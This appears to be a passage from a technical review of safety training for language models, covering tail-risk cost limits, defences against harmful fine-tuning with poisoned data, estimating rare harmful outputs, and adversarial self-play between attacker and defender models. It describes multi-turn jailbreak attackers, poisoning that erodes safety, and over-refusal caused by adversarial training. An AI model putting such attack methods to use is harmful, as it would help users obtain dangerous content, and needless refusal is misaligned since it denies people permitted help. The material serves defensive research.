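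RAD and Safe RLHF use different training algorithms, so a difference between their scores need not come from RAD's tail weights. The most informative control is RAD with uniform weights, which aims at roughly the same thing as an average limit. It scored 92%, against 93% for Safe RLHF, so the change of algorithm seems to have contributed little. The rise to 97% therefore probably comes from the tail weights, although the uniform runs varied by 5 points.

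The CVaR models gave more safe answers than Safe RLHF, even though their average cost was higher and they would have been rated less safe by that measure. Their worst tenth of responses improved, while the rest became somewhat less emphatically safe. This is the desired effect of a tail limit, since making a refusal even more guarded helps nobody.

The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of prompts that researchers built to draw out harmful answers. The exponential and power versions beat Safe RLHF fairly clearly. CVaR's lead of 28.6% to 24.9% is well within the variation between seeds, and the uniform and Wang versions lost slightly more often than they won. Safe RLHF and all the RAD models beat the reference model by a wide margin. Weighting the tail of one set of prompts appears to help only modestly on another set.

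According to the reward model, the VaR, CVaR and linear versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF, and the other four were about equal to it. The less helpful group included the safest version by the cost model's count. The best choice from this study would be the exponential or power weights, which improved safety on both tests with no measured loss of helpfulness. Both are rather mild, since under the settings used, neither counts the very worst response more than about three times as much as the average does.

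### Limiting how many answers get worse

A chance constraint suits a different problem, which arises after safety training. Customers often train a finished model further on their own data, which can undo its safety, especially if the data contain harmful examples. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to prevent this by limiting the share of safe answers that become less likely.

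They first show that a limit on average damage can still allow severe damage to some answers. Let Z ≥ 0 be the damage to a randomly chosen safe answer. If the average of Z may be as high as μ, a share s of answers can still suffer damage above a level k whenever s × k < μ. For example, if the average may be as high as 0.1 and damage above 1 is unacceptable, almost 10% of answers can suffer unacceptable damage.

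The proposition is correct, but if costs are never negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of responses with costs above k to μ/k, which is 10% here. A developer could therefore reach any target share by lowering μ. Safe RLHF allows negative costs, which remove this limit, and this is a stronger objection to it than the proposition is.

For each of 5,000 harmless answers, Entesari and Fazlyab measure the damage d as the fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability since further training began. Their chance constraint is

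P(d > 0.1) ≤ 5%

A value of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less likely. The left side jumps whenever an answer crosses the line, and gradient methods cannot work with jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a larger, smoother quantity. An exponential would turn the constraint into a limit on entropic risk. In the experiments they use a ramp, and with their settings the condition becomes

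average of max(10 × d, 0) ≤ 0.05

In the form used to train the model, the chance constraint is therefore an average limit on a rectified cost. It keeps the average positive damage at or below 0.005, and Markov's inequality then ensures that no more than 5% of answers have damage above 0.1. Rectifying the cost protects the tail because answers that became more likely count as zero damage, so they can't offset damage to other answers.

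The training method also differs from Safe RLHF's in having no multiplier that builds up over time. At each step, the algorithm computes the update from the customer's data and checks whether it would move the model towards the limit too fast. If so, it makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use it to keep machines inside a safe region. The method roughly doubles the time per step, and its guarantee assumes exact measurements, whereas the experiments estimated the damage from ten safe answers at a time.

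To test the method, Entesari and Fazlyab poisoned the customer's data. They first trained three models on the safe answers. Then they trained each on 1,000 examples, half from a task and half made up of harmful prompts and responses. A classifier judged the models' responses to 700 other harmful prompts. The table covers two of the three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive and solving school mathematics problems.

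| Model and task | Harmful before | Harmful after, no defence | Harmful after, chance constraint | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, reviews | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% | 97.3% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 9B, reviews | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| Qwen 9B, mathematics | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
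| Llama 8B, reviews | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept the share of harmful responses close to its starting level in every case. A larger poisoned share made little difference. On the review task with the smaller Qwen model, raising the poisoned share from 5% to 50% increased harmful responses from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, and from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defence. Accuracy fell slightly on reviews, but on mathematics it fell sharply for two of the three models.

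Two of the seven rival defences sometimes left less harm than the chance constraint, with slightly lower rates of harmful responses on the review task for the larger Qwen model. Entesari and Fazlyab reply that these rivals often stay safe because they fail to learn the task. On mathematics with the smaller Qwen model, the two rivals reached about 14% accuracy, half as much as with the chance constraint. This is a reasonable argument for the method, since the aim was to learn the task without losing safety, but it does not support the abstract's claim that the method consistently outperforms the others.

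The results for the tail are less encouraging. On the larger Qwen model, the harm score at the 90th percentile rose from 0.78 before the poisoned training to between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the task, even though the overall share of harmful responses barely changed. For the smaller model on the review task, the 99th percentile was 0.95 with the defence, compared with 0.96 before the poisoned training and 0.99 without a defence, so the worst responses were still almost certainly harmful.

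A limit set relative to a reference also preserves the reference's flaws. The initial training on safe answers raised the share of harmful responses from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% for the larger Qwen model. Keeping harm at that level would satisfy the constraint but would do little to reassure a user. The constraint also applies to 5,000 fixed answers rather than to the model's current responses, so a model could keep each of those answers about as likely as before and still learn to answer some other request harmfully. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge this limitation and suggest scoring the model's own responses in future work.

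### How far into the tail a limit reaches

In all these methods, the developer chooses how much of the distribution counts as the tail, and the tails chosen so far have been large. Chaudhary and colleagues trained on the worst 20% to 40% of responses. RAD's CVaR weights covered the worst 10%. Entesari and Fazlyab allowed 5% of safe answers to exceed the permitted damage.

For rare harms these shares are too large to change much. Suppose that costs are never negative and that only 1% of responses cause any harm. The worst 10% then contains all the harm there is, plus many responses with a cost of 0, and

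CVaR at 90% = average cost / 0.1

A limit of 1 on this CVaR is equivalent to a limit of 0.1 on the average. That is why models A and B scored the same at 99%, and they would also tie at 90%, with 1 each. CVaR gives severe harm more weight than frequent harm only when the chosen share is smaller than the share of responses that do harm. For a model that is already fairly safe, a CVaR limit at 90% on a rectified cost is therefore equivalent to a limit on the average. If costs can be negative, the CVaR limit does more than an average limit, because it excludes the very safe responses that would otherwise offset the bad ones.

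The same reasoning shows which CVaR level would be suitable. If a dangerous answer with a severity of 1,000 appears once in 100,000 responses, and rude answers with a severity of 1 make up 1% of responses, each kind contributes 0.01 to the average. Each also contributes 0.1 to CVaR at 90% and, if it were the only harm present, would give a CVaR of 1 at 99%. At 99.999%, CVaR counts only the dangerous answer and equals 1,000. A developer who wants the limit to respond mainly to that answer must use the worst 0.001% of responses, but a training batch of a few hundred will almost never contain one.

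## How rare a harm sampling can detect

Suppose two language models behave identically, except that one of them gives working instructions for a nerve agent once in every million responses. If a developer samples 4,000 responses from each, there is a 99.6% chance that the instructions never appear. In that case, the average cost, VaR, CVaR at every level and each quantile in a dominance comparison all fail to reveal which model is dangerous, because the developer computes them from the same 4,000 scores. A tail measure would give the instructions more weight than an average would, but only if they appeared in the sample.

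Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that if the probability of a failure is far below 1/n, the failure rate in n samples is almost always 0, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. RAD, the method based on stochastic dominance, has the same limitation, although Chittepu and colleagues pooled the samples from all their processors to increase the sample size.

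### The rule of three

A clean sample still says something about how common a failure can be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can look for the p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the rate. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

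| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 83 | 3.5% |
| 4,000 | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The first row is the number of red-teaming prompts that Zhang and colleagues took from the Safe RLHF study to test safety. A model that answered all of them safely could still give a harmful answer to one such prompt in 30. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a bound of one in a million from three million to about 4.7 million.

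A large company can generate three million responses fairly easily, but making them count as three million independent trials is harder. Suppose a model fails on only one prompt in 100,000. A developer who tests 2,000 prompts has a 98% chance of including no such prompt, and sampling each prompt another thousand times does not lower that chance.

Somebody also has to recognise the failures. The moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF found 64% of severe cases. At that detection rate, the developer would need about 4.7 million responses for the same bound. At the moderation model's false-alarm rate of 2.65%, people would also have to review about 124,000 harmless responses. The results apply only to the version of the language model tested, so a retrained model needs a new test.

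### What a small rate means in use

Whether a failure rate of one in a million is low enough depends on how much people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a service answers a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day.

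At that scale, 7,000 failures a week hardly matter if they are rude remarks, but they matter a great deal if they are usable instructions for a nerve agent. To average fewer than one such answer a day, a developer needs a rate below one in a billion. Showing this by plain sampling would take three billion clean trials, as many responses as the service gives in three days. After a clean test of 4,000 responses, the 95% bound would still allow 750,000 failures a day.

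### Training on a handful of responses

Training uses much smaller samples than testing. In a batch of 512 responses, CVaR at 99% is the average cost of about the five worst responses, and CVaR at 99.9% depends only on the worst one. A dangerous answer that the model gives once in 100,000 responses appears in about one batch in 200.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) analyses how tail training loses learning signal. The standard method runs a batch of episodes and updates the policy using only the worst fraction, α, of them. Because it discards the rest, it uses its data less efficiently than ordinary training by a factor of 1/α, which is 100 when α is 1%.

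The signal also vanishes when all the episodes in the worst share have the same return, or total reward. The standard update weights each of these episodes by the gap between its return and the return at the edge of that share. Equal returns make every gap zero, so the policy does not change.

Greenberg and colleagues show this in a maze with two routes to a target. A guard on the short route sometimes demands a large payment, while the long route is safe. During standard CVaR training, as many as 90% of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard, so they all had the same low return. An episode that found the safe route would have had too high a return to be among the worst 5%, so the algorithm would have discarded it. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

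A language model trained on a rectified cost would have a similar problem once unsafe responses became rare. If none of the 512 responses is unsafe, the worst five all have a cost of 0 and the tail update is zero. With Safe RLHF's log-odds scores, the worst five would still differ, but they would be the safe responses scored as least clearly safe, and training would make them more guarded.

To remedy this in the maze, Greenberg and colleagues began training with the whole batch and gradually narrowed to the worst share, as Chaudhary and colleagues later did with language models. They also used a second algorithm that learned which conditions led to bad episodes and produced those conditions more often. They proved that sampling directly from the worst share would reduce the variance of the update enough to cancel the factor of 1/α, and their method let them train for the worst 1%.

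This requires control over the conditions. A language model's developer controls the prompts used in training, and could train more often on those that tend to lead to harm. But an algorithm that learns from bad outcomes needs examples of them first, so it would be slow to find a kind of prompt that had never produced one.

### A certificate for the average

A developer can at least account for the uncertainty that sampling leaves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF. The resulting method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), follows the Seldonian framework, a family of methods that return a trained model only if there is enough evidence that it meets a stated requirement.

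HC-RLHF divides the prompts into two sets. It trains a candidate model on the first set, under a stricter limit than the one it must finally meet:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ threshold

The margin is needed because training checks the model against the same data repeatedly, which can make the model look safer than it is. K shrinks as the training batch and the test set grow. The margin also slightly weakens safety compensation. A response with a cost far below the average increases the standard deviation, so it offsets high-cost responses less than it would under a plain average limit.

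The candidate then answers the second set of prompts, which played no part in its training. From the m costs, the program computes an upper bound on the true average:

upper bound = sample average + t × (sample standard deviation) / √m

Here, t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the permitted error rate, δ. If the upper bound is within the limit, the program returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to an earlier model.

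With δ at 0.1, the procedure should have at most a 10% chance of approving a model whose average cost is above the limit. This does not limit the share of responses that are harmful. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses are unsafe and cost +10, and the rest cost −12. On 4,000 test prompts, the sample average will be about −7.6, the standard deviation 8.8 and the upper bound −7.4, so the model passes a limit of 0.

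Even the meaning of that limit is uncertain, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons between responses, without the labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe in Safe RLHF. The test can show that the average score is below the limit, but the limit has no fixed relation to harm.

Rare, severe harms also make the test's main assumption, that the sample average follows a normal distribution, less reliable. That assumption is usually reasonable for 4,000 responses with moderate costs. But if cost measures severity, a sample that misses a rare catastrophe has both a low average and a low standard deviation, so the upper bound is far too low.

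Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which needs no normal distribution but does need a known range of costs. If costs run from 0 to M, the bound becomes

upper bound = sample average + M × √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

With a maximum severity of 1,000,000, 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1, the second term is about 17,000. The bound is valid but too loose to enforce a limit of 0.05, which would take about 460 trillion responses. If every sampled response had a cost of 0, about 46 million would be enough by the reasoning behind the rule of three, but that is still over 10,000 times the size of the test.

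The experiments ran HC-RLHF 30 times with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,000 training prompts, and it never returned a model that broke the limit of 0. By the rule of three, 30 runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, which only just supports the promised rate. The runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment did not show how well the test rejects bad ones.

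A larger experiment used 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test, with one run at each of five thresholds. HC-RLHF met all five. Safe RLHF met the thresholds of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. The two methods use different training algorithms, so the margin may not explain the whole difference.

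Certifying the average was a choice, because the Seldonian framework also lets the user set a requirement such as a probability of harm of at most 5%, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains. A test of that kind would count unsafe responses instead of averaging their costs, so very safe answers could not offset them. If none of 4,000 responses were unsafe and δ were 0.1, the test could certify a rate of harm below about one in 1,700. That limit would be much more informative to users than a certified average, but it is still far above one in a million.

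### Forecasting from near misses

Plain sampling uses only what the model wrote. But a developer can also compute the probability of a particular harmful sentence, even if the model has never produced it. Jones and colleagues use such probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred.

A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the aim is to predict the highest probability among many more queries than the developer has tested.

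The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for a broad class of distributions the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The program fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. In terms of p, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, that factor is two-thirds:

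| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly find no harmful responses here, but under the forecast, a user among the next 100,000 may have a real chance of eliciting one.

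In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested four versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, so they overestimated the risk more often than they underestimated it. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

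The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Such forecasts can show that a clean test is misleading, but they are too rough to certify that a model meets a strict limit.

It is also unclear how far the line can be extended. Deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this needs only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That is plausible if the worst queries are more extreme versions of ones already in the test. A failure with a separate cause, such as an unusual phrase that changes the model's behaviour, might not show up in the ten highest scores. The method also requires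 evaluators to describe the harmful behaviour in advance, and it assumes that users send the same kinds of queries as the test contains.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton studied a simpler problem in which they could check estimates against the true rates. They gave random strings of tokens to small language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a model would give a particular next token the highest probability. The true rates, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

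One family of methods uses importance sampling, which makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate. Suppose that a failure occurs only on inputs with a total probability of one in a million, and that a program finds a way to sample these inputs 10% of the time. Each failure now appears 100,000 times too often, so it counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. In 1,000 samples there will be about 100 failures, which count as 0.001 in total, and dividing by 1,000 recovers the true rate of one in a million. The difficulty is finding any inputs that cause the failure.

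The other family works with activations, the numbers a network computes internally. The leading method splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. A sample of 65,536 inputs would give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce the rare token even if no real input in the sample did. The method works well only if the two parts vary independently.

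Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than the activation method, and that both were better than plain sampling. But they had first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, partly because their measure of error could not handle an estimate of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a developer would not know those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. The activation method avoided zeros but usually overestimated the probabilities.

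Parulekar and Liu's method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten activations is kept at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Its estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method did better because its estimates tended to be high. For catastrophic harm, a developer may reasonably prefer an estimate that is usually too high to one that is sometimes far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their severe underestimates to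 a poor match between the activations and the distribution they had fitted to them, so this method also depends on an assumption about a tail that nobody has observed.

Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that is closer to the problem of harmful chatbot answers, because it studies complete responses rather than single tokens from a four-layer model. The method estimates how often a model would answer a given prompt harmfully. It uses importance sampling with a version of the model altered to behave unsafely, and needs far fewer samples than plain sampling. The estimate covers one prompt at a time, so the developer still has to know which prompts users will send and how often.

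## Hostile users and the choice of prompts to average over

A model's average cost depends partly on the prompts. Safe RLHF averages cost over D, which Dai and colleagues define as the distribution of prompts used in reinforcement learning. Even their stricter first formulation, in which every response must cost at most 0, covers only prompts from D. The developer chooses D, and a hostile user can type prompts outside it.

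### How the mix sets the average

Suppose that safe responses cost −12 and unsafe ones +10, and that a model answers every hostile prompt harmfully and every other prompt safely. If 0.1% of prompts are hostile, the average cost is

0.999 × (−12) + 0.001 × 10 = −11.978

The average cost would be −12 without the hostile prompts. They raise it by only 0.022, which leaves it almost 9 points below a threshold of −3. Under Safe RLHF's update rule, with λ at 1 and α at 0.04, that increase would change λ by less than 0.1%. Yet if the service answers a billion queries a day, the hostile prompts lead to a million harmful answers daily.

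The same model would have an average cost of −9.8 if 10% of the prompts were hostile, and −1 if half were. Only the last figure exceeds the limit. A developer can therefore tighten an average limit by adding hostile prompts to the training mix, without changing the threshold.

At the start of each round, Dai and colleagues adjusted the proportions of four kinds of prompt: those unrelated to safety, safety prompts that the model already handled well, safety prompts that it did not, and prompts from red-teaming. The first round relied mainly on public safety datasets. As the model learned to handle most of those prompts, the researchers began to attack it themselves. Before the second and third rounds, they studied the attacks that worked and added prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data did not cover.

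Updating the prompts is better than keeping a fixed list, because the model trains on its own known failures. But it means that the threshold of −3 applied to a different mix of prompts in each of the last two rounds. The researchers also collected the red-teaming prompts for the final evaluation before the last round of training, so the 2.45% rate of harmful responses is weak evidence about attacks designed for the finished model.

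### Repeated attempts

A hostile user can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In the earlier example, a prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has an average cost of −11.78, which looks very safe. But a user who sends it 100 times will probably get at least one harmful answer. To keep that user's chance below 5%, the developer would have to reduce the rate of harmful answers to about one in 2,000.

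Real attempts are not independent. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with an automated attacker that spreads its request over several turns of conversation. The attacker had ten strategies for each of 158 harmful requests. After the researchers' safety training, 37.5% of the strategies worked, and at least one of the ten worked for 79.1% of the requests. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every request, the second figure would have been 99.1%. It was lower probably because the model resisted some requests far better than others, so ten attempts at a well-defended request often all failed. A person who learns from each refusal could do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

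### Four quantities to limit

The developer can choose among at least four things to average over. In the formulas below, x is a prompt, y a response and b the cost limit. The last column applies each limit to an invented model, with b at −3 and δ, the permitted chance of a success, at 5%. Each hostile prompt in this model's training mix draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, but one rewording outside the mix does so 60% of the time.

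| What the developer limits | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all prompts | E[C(x, y)] ≤ b, with x from D | about −12, passes |
| Average over each prompt's responses | E[C(x, y)] ≤ b for each x in the training mix | at most −11.78, passes |
| One user's n attempts | P(C(xᵢ, yᵢ) > 0 for at least one i) ≤ δ | 63% for n = 100, fails |
| Worst prompt in a set S | max over x in S of E[C(x, y)] ≤ b | +1.2, fails |

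A limit on the average over all prompts protects people who send typical prompts. It reduces helpfulness the least, because the model can give risky answers where they get the most reward, as long as the average stays within the limit.

A separate limit for each prompt stops safe answers about cooking from offsetting harmful answers about burglary. Safe and harmful answers to the same prompt can still offset each other, so under a threshold of −3 the model may answer a prompt harmfully up to 41% of the time. Separate limits also make ambiguous questions harder to answer. A question about a lethal dose may come from a nurse or from somebody planning a murder, and safe answers to other prompts can no longer offset the risk of answering it.

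A limit on unsafe responses across all of a user's attempts is closest to the original robot problem. In the hazard task, costs add up over the 1,000 steps of an episode. Safe RLHF ends the episode after one response, so costs don't add up across a user's attempts. A developer could instead treat all of a user's requests as one episode and limit the expected number of unsafe responses to 0.05, which would also hold the chance of any unsafe response to at most 5%. The model would then have to become much stricter with everybody or more guarded with people who repeatedly make suspicious requests. Some of those people will be novelists or security researchers, and a determined attacker can avoid the limit by opening several accounts.

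A limit on the worst prompt in a set is mathematically the same as a limit on every prompt in that set. Here, though, S can include rewordings that nobody has written yet, so the developer must search for the worst one. Limiting the worst prompt gives the most protection against a hostile user, but it can also reduce helpfulness the most, because many attacks imitate harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. An adversarial training method called LLM-LAT almost eliminated harmful answers from a Llama model, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

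### When the mix changes

Constrained policies can break their limits in new conditions even without an attacker. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms to train policies that manage diabetes in simulated patients. Policies that met their constraints in training often violated safety requirements on patients they had not seen. Similarly, the statistical test that Chittepu and colleagues added to Safe RLHF certifies the average only for the distribution the test prompts came from.

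CVaR, the average cost of the worst responses, might seem to solve this. It does protect against some changes, as a standard identity shows. *A Short and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) uses it in this form:

CVaR at level a = highest average cost under any mix q with q ≤ p / (1 − a)

Here p is the original probability of each case, and a case is a prompt and its response. CVaR at the 99% level is the worst average that anyone could produce by changing how common the existing cases are, without making any case more than 100 times as common as it was.

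In the first example, 0.1% of prompts were hostile and all of them drew harmful answers. Multiplying their share by 100 makes it 10%, which gives a CVaR at 99% of −9.8. The model still meets a threshold of −3. But a hostile user's prompts may all be hostile, which is 1,000 times the original share. CVaR at 99.9% covers that change and equals +10.

No CVaR level covers a prompt that is missing from the training mix, because its frequency is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. If a new trick always works but never appears in training, and the model answers every training prompt safely, CVaR is −12 at every level. A CVaR limit over the training mix therefore makes a model robust only to limited changes in the frequency of cases already in the mix. This may be one reason the tail weights that Chittepu and colleagues tested helped less on HarmBench than on prompts like those in training.

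Distributionally robust optimisation addresses the problem more directly. The developer defines a set U of plausible mixes and limits the highest average over all of them:

max over mixes q in U of E[C(x, y)] ≤ b

The choice of U decides what this achieves. In one version, a share 1 − ε of the cases keeps its original mix and an opponent re-weights the rest. According to *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the worst average is then

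(1 − ε) × average + ε × CVaR

With ε at 10% and CVaR at the 99.9% level, the example gives 0.9 × (−11.978) + 0.1 × 10, or about −9.8. The model passes again because safe responses can still offset harmful ones under a robust limit on an average.

Other versions let the cases change by a limited distance, which can bring in new prompts. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that, for a cost that is linear in the changes, the worst CVaR exceeds the original by an amount that grows with the distance allowed and is larger for smaller tails. This is hard to apply to text because changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, and an attack may share almost no words with the request it disguises.

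*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) apply the idea to learning from human preferences. According to the second paper, a policy may fail on a new type of prompt because its reward signal does not generalise. A cost model can fail in the same way. If it scores a harmful answer to an unfamiliar prompt as safe, even a limit on the cost of the worst prompt will not catch that answer.

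### Training against an attacker

Instead of defining the set of possible attacks in advance, researchers can train a second model to find them. The attacker rewrites requests, the defender responds, and a judge scores the result. Liu and colleagues write the aim as

min over attackers, max over defenders of E[r(x, y)]

where r, between −1 and 1, is the judge's score for the response. The two models are at a Nash equilibrium if neither could do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Liu and colleagues prove that the defender's response to any prompt then scores at least 0, which they count as safe.

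The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly 0. Let V be the average score at equilibrium. The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so V is at least 0. If any prompt led to a score below V, the attacker would switch to it, so every prompt must lead to a score of at least V, and therefore at least 0. This limit covers even the worst possible prompt, but it relies on the judge being right and on training reaching an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

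In the Self-RedTeam method, one model plays both attacker and defender. Half of the original requests are harmless. The attacker rewrites these to look dangerous and earns reward if the defender refuses them, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. On a public set of adversarial prompts, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before this training and 37.2% afterwards. Training the defender on fixed attacks reduced the rate only to 50.5%.

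*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for the attacker and defender. It rewards the attacker for making the defender comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, rather than simply for lowering the defender's score, which the attacker could do by making the defender write nonsense. On HarmBench's prepared attacks, the success rate fell from 31.6% to 4.7% for a Qwen model and from 25.0% to 7.4% for a Llama model.

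Attacks adapted to the trained Qwen model succeeded more often than attacks prepared in advance. Three programs that adapted their attacks this way succeeded on 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3% of requests. The most successful program produces text that people can't read, and Paulus and colleagues had trained the model only against readable attacks.

The training also made the Llama model refuse more harmless prompts designed to resemble attacks. It answered 69.9% of them, down from 98.8%, although its compliance on another test of harmless prompts rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The Qwen model's compliance fell much less on the first test, from 100% to 94.4%, and slightly on the second, from 82.4% to 81.2%.

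Letting the attacker keep learning during training seems to make the model safer, but by varying amounts. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, attack success against the Qwen model rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 16.6% on another set. Attack success was higher still, at 14.1% and 30.8%, when the judge scored one response at a time instead of comparing two. In *From Strategy Search to Policy Learning* (2025), freezing the attacker raised attack success by 12.8%, and most of the benefit of joint training came in the first two rounds.

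*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) reports a similar advantage for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Attack success on one benchmark was 31.01% after training against a fixed attacker and 17.84% after joint training. However, the strongest attacker from joint training succeeded against the final defender 49.82% of the time, compared with 92.59% against the original model.

The attacker can also get worse during training, which makes the defence look better than it is. *MAGIC* (2026) trains separate attacker and defender models. Yu and colleagues tested its attacker on four models not used in its training. After 300 training steps, the attacker succeeded 14.3% of the time, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker. They describe two causes of such failures. The attacker settles on a few tricks that earn high rewards, and the defender loses its resistance to earlier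 attacks.

Their own method, DACE, gives the attacker extra reward for using neglected combinations of 12 kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. It also stores successful attacks and reuses them to train later versions of the defender. After 300 steps, its attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on the same four models, including 65.0% against Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how the defenders, all trained from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fared on HarmBench requests.

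| Training | Plain requests | Most successful single-turn program | Multi-turn attack, per strategy | Multi-turn attack, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 75.0% | 50.7% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 66.9% | 50.4% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 13.4% | 54.7% | 43.0% | 85.4% |
| DACE | 12.2% | 42.8% | 37.5% | 79.1% |

DACE gives the best result in every column, but results vary more between columns than between methods. Throughout training, DACE's attacker beat the defender of the same round only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time. A developer who watched only that figure would badly underestimate what other attackers could do. The training covered only single-turn attacks, and the last two columns show that the defence carries over only partly to a different kind of attack.

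Success rates also don't measure how useful the harmful answers are. Over three rounds of training in *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76%, while the average rating for how convincing its successes were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. Counting all successes equally would suggest that the defence was getting worse, even though the attacks kept less of the original harmful intent.

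Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and no output classifiers, so the rates can be used to compare training methods but not to measure the safety of current commercial services. Pandit and colleagues trained with a fixed penalty instead of an adapting attacker, and they say their models may not remain safe as jailbreak prompts evolve.

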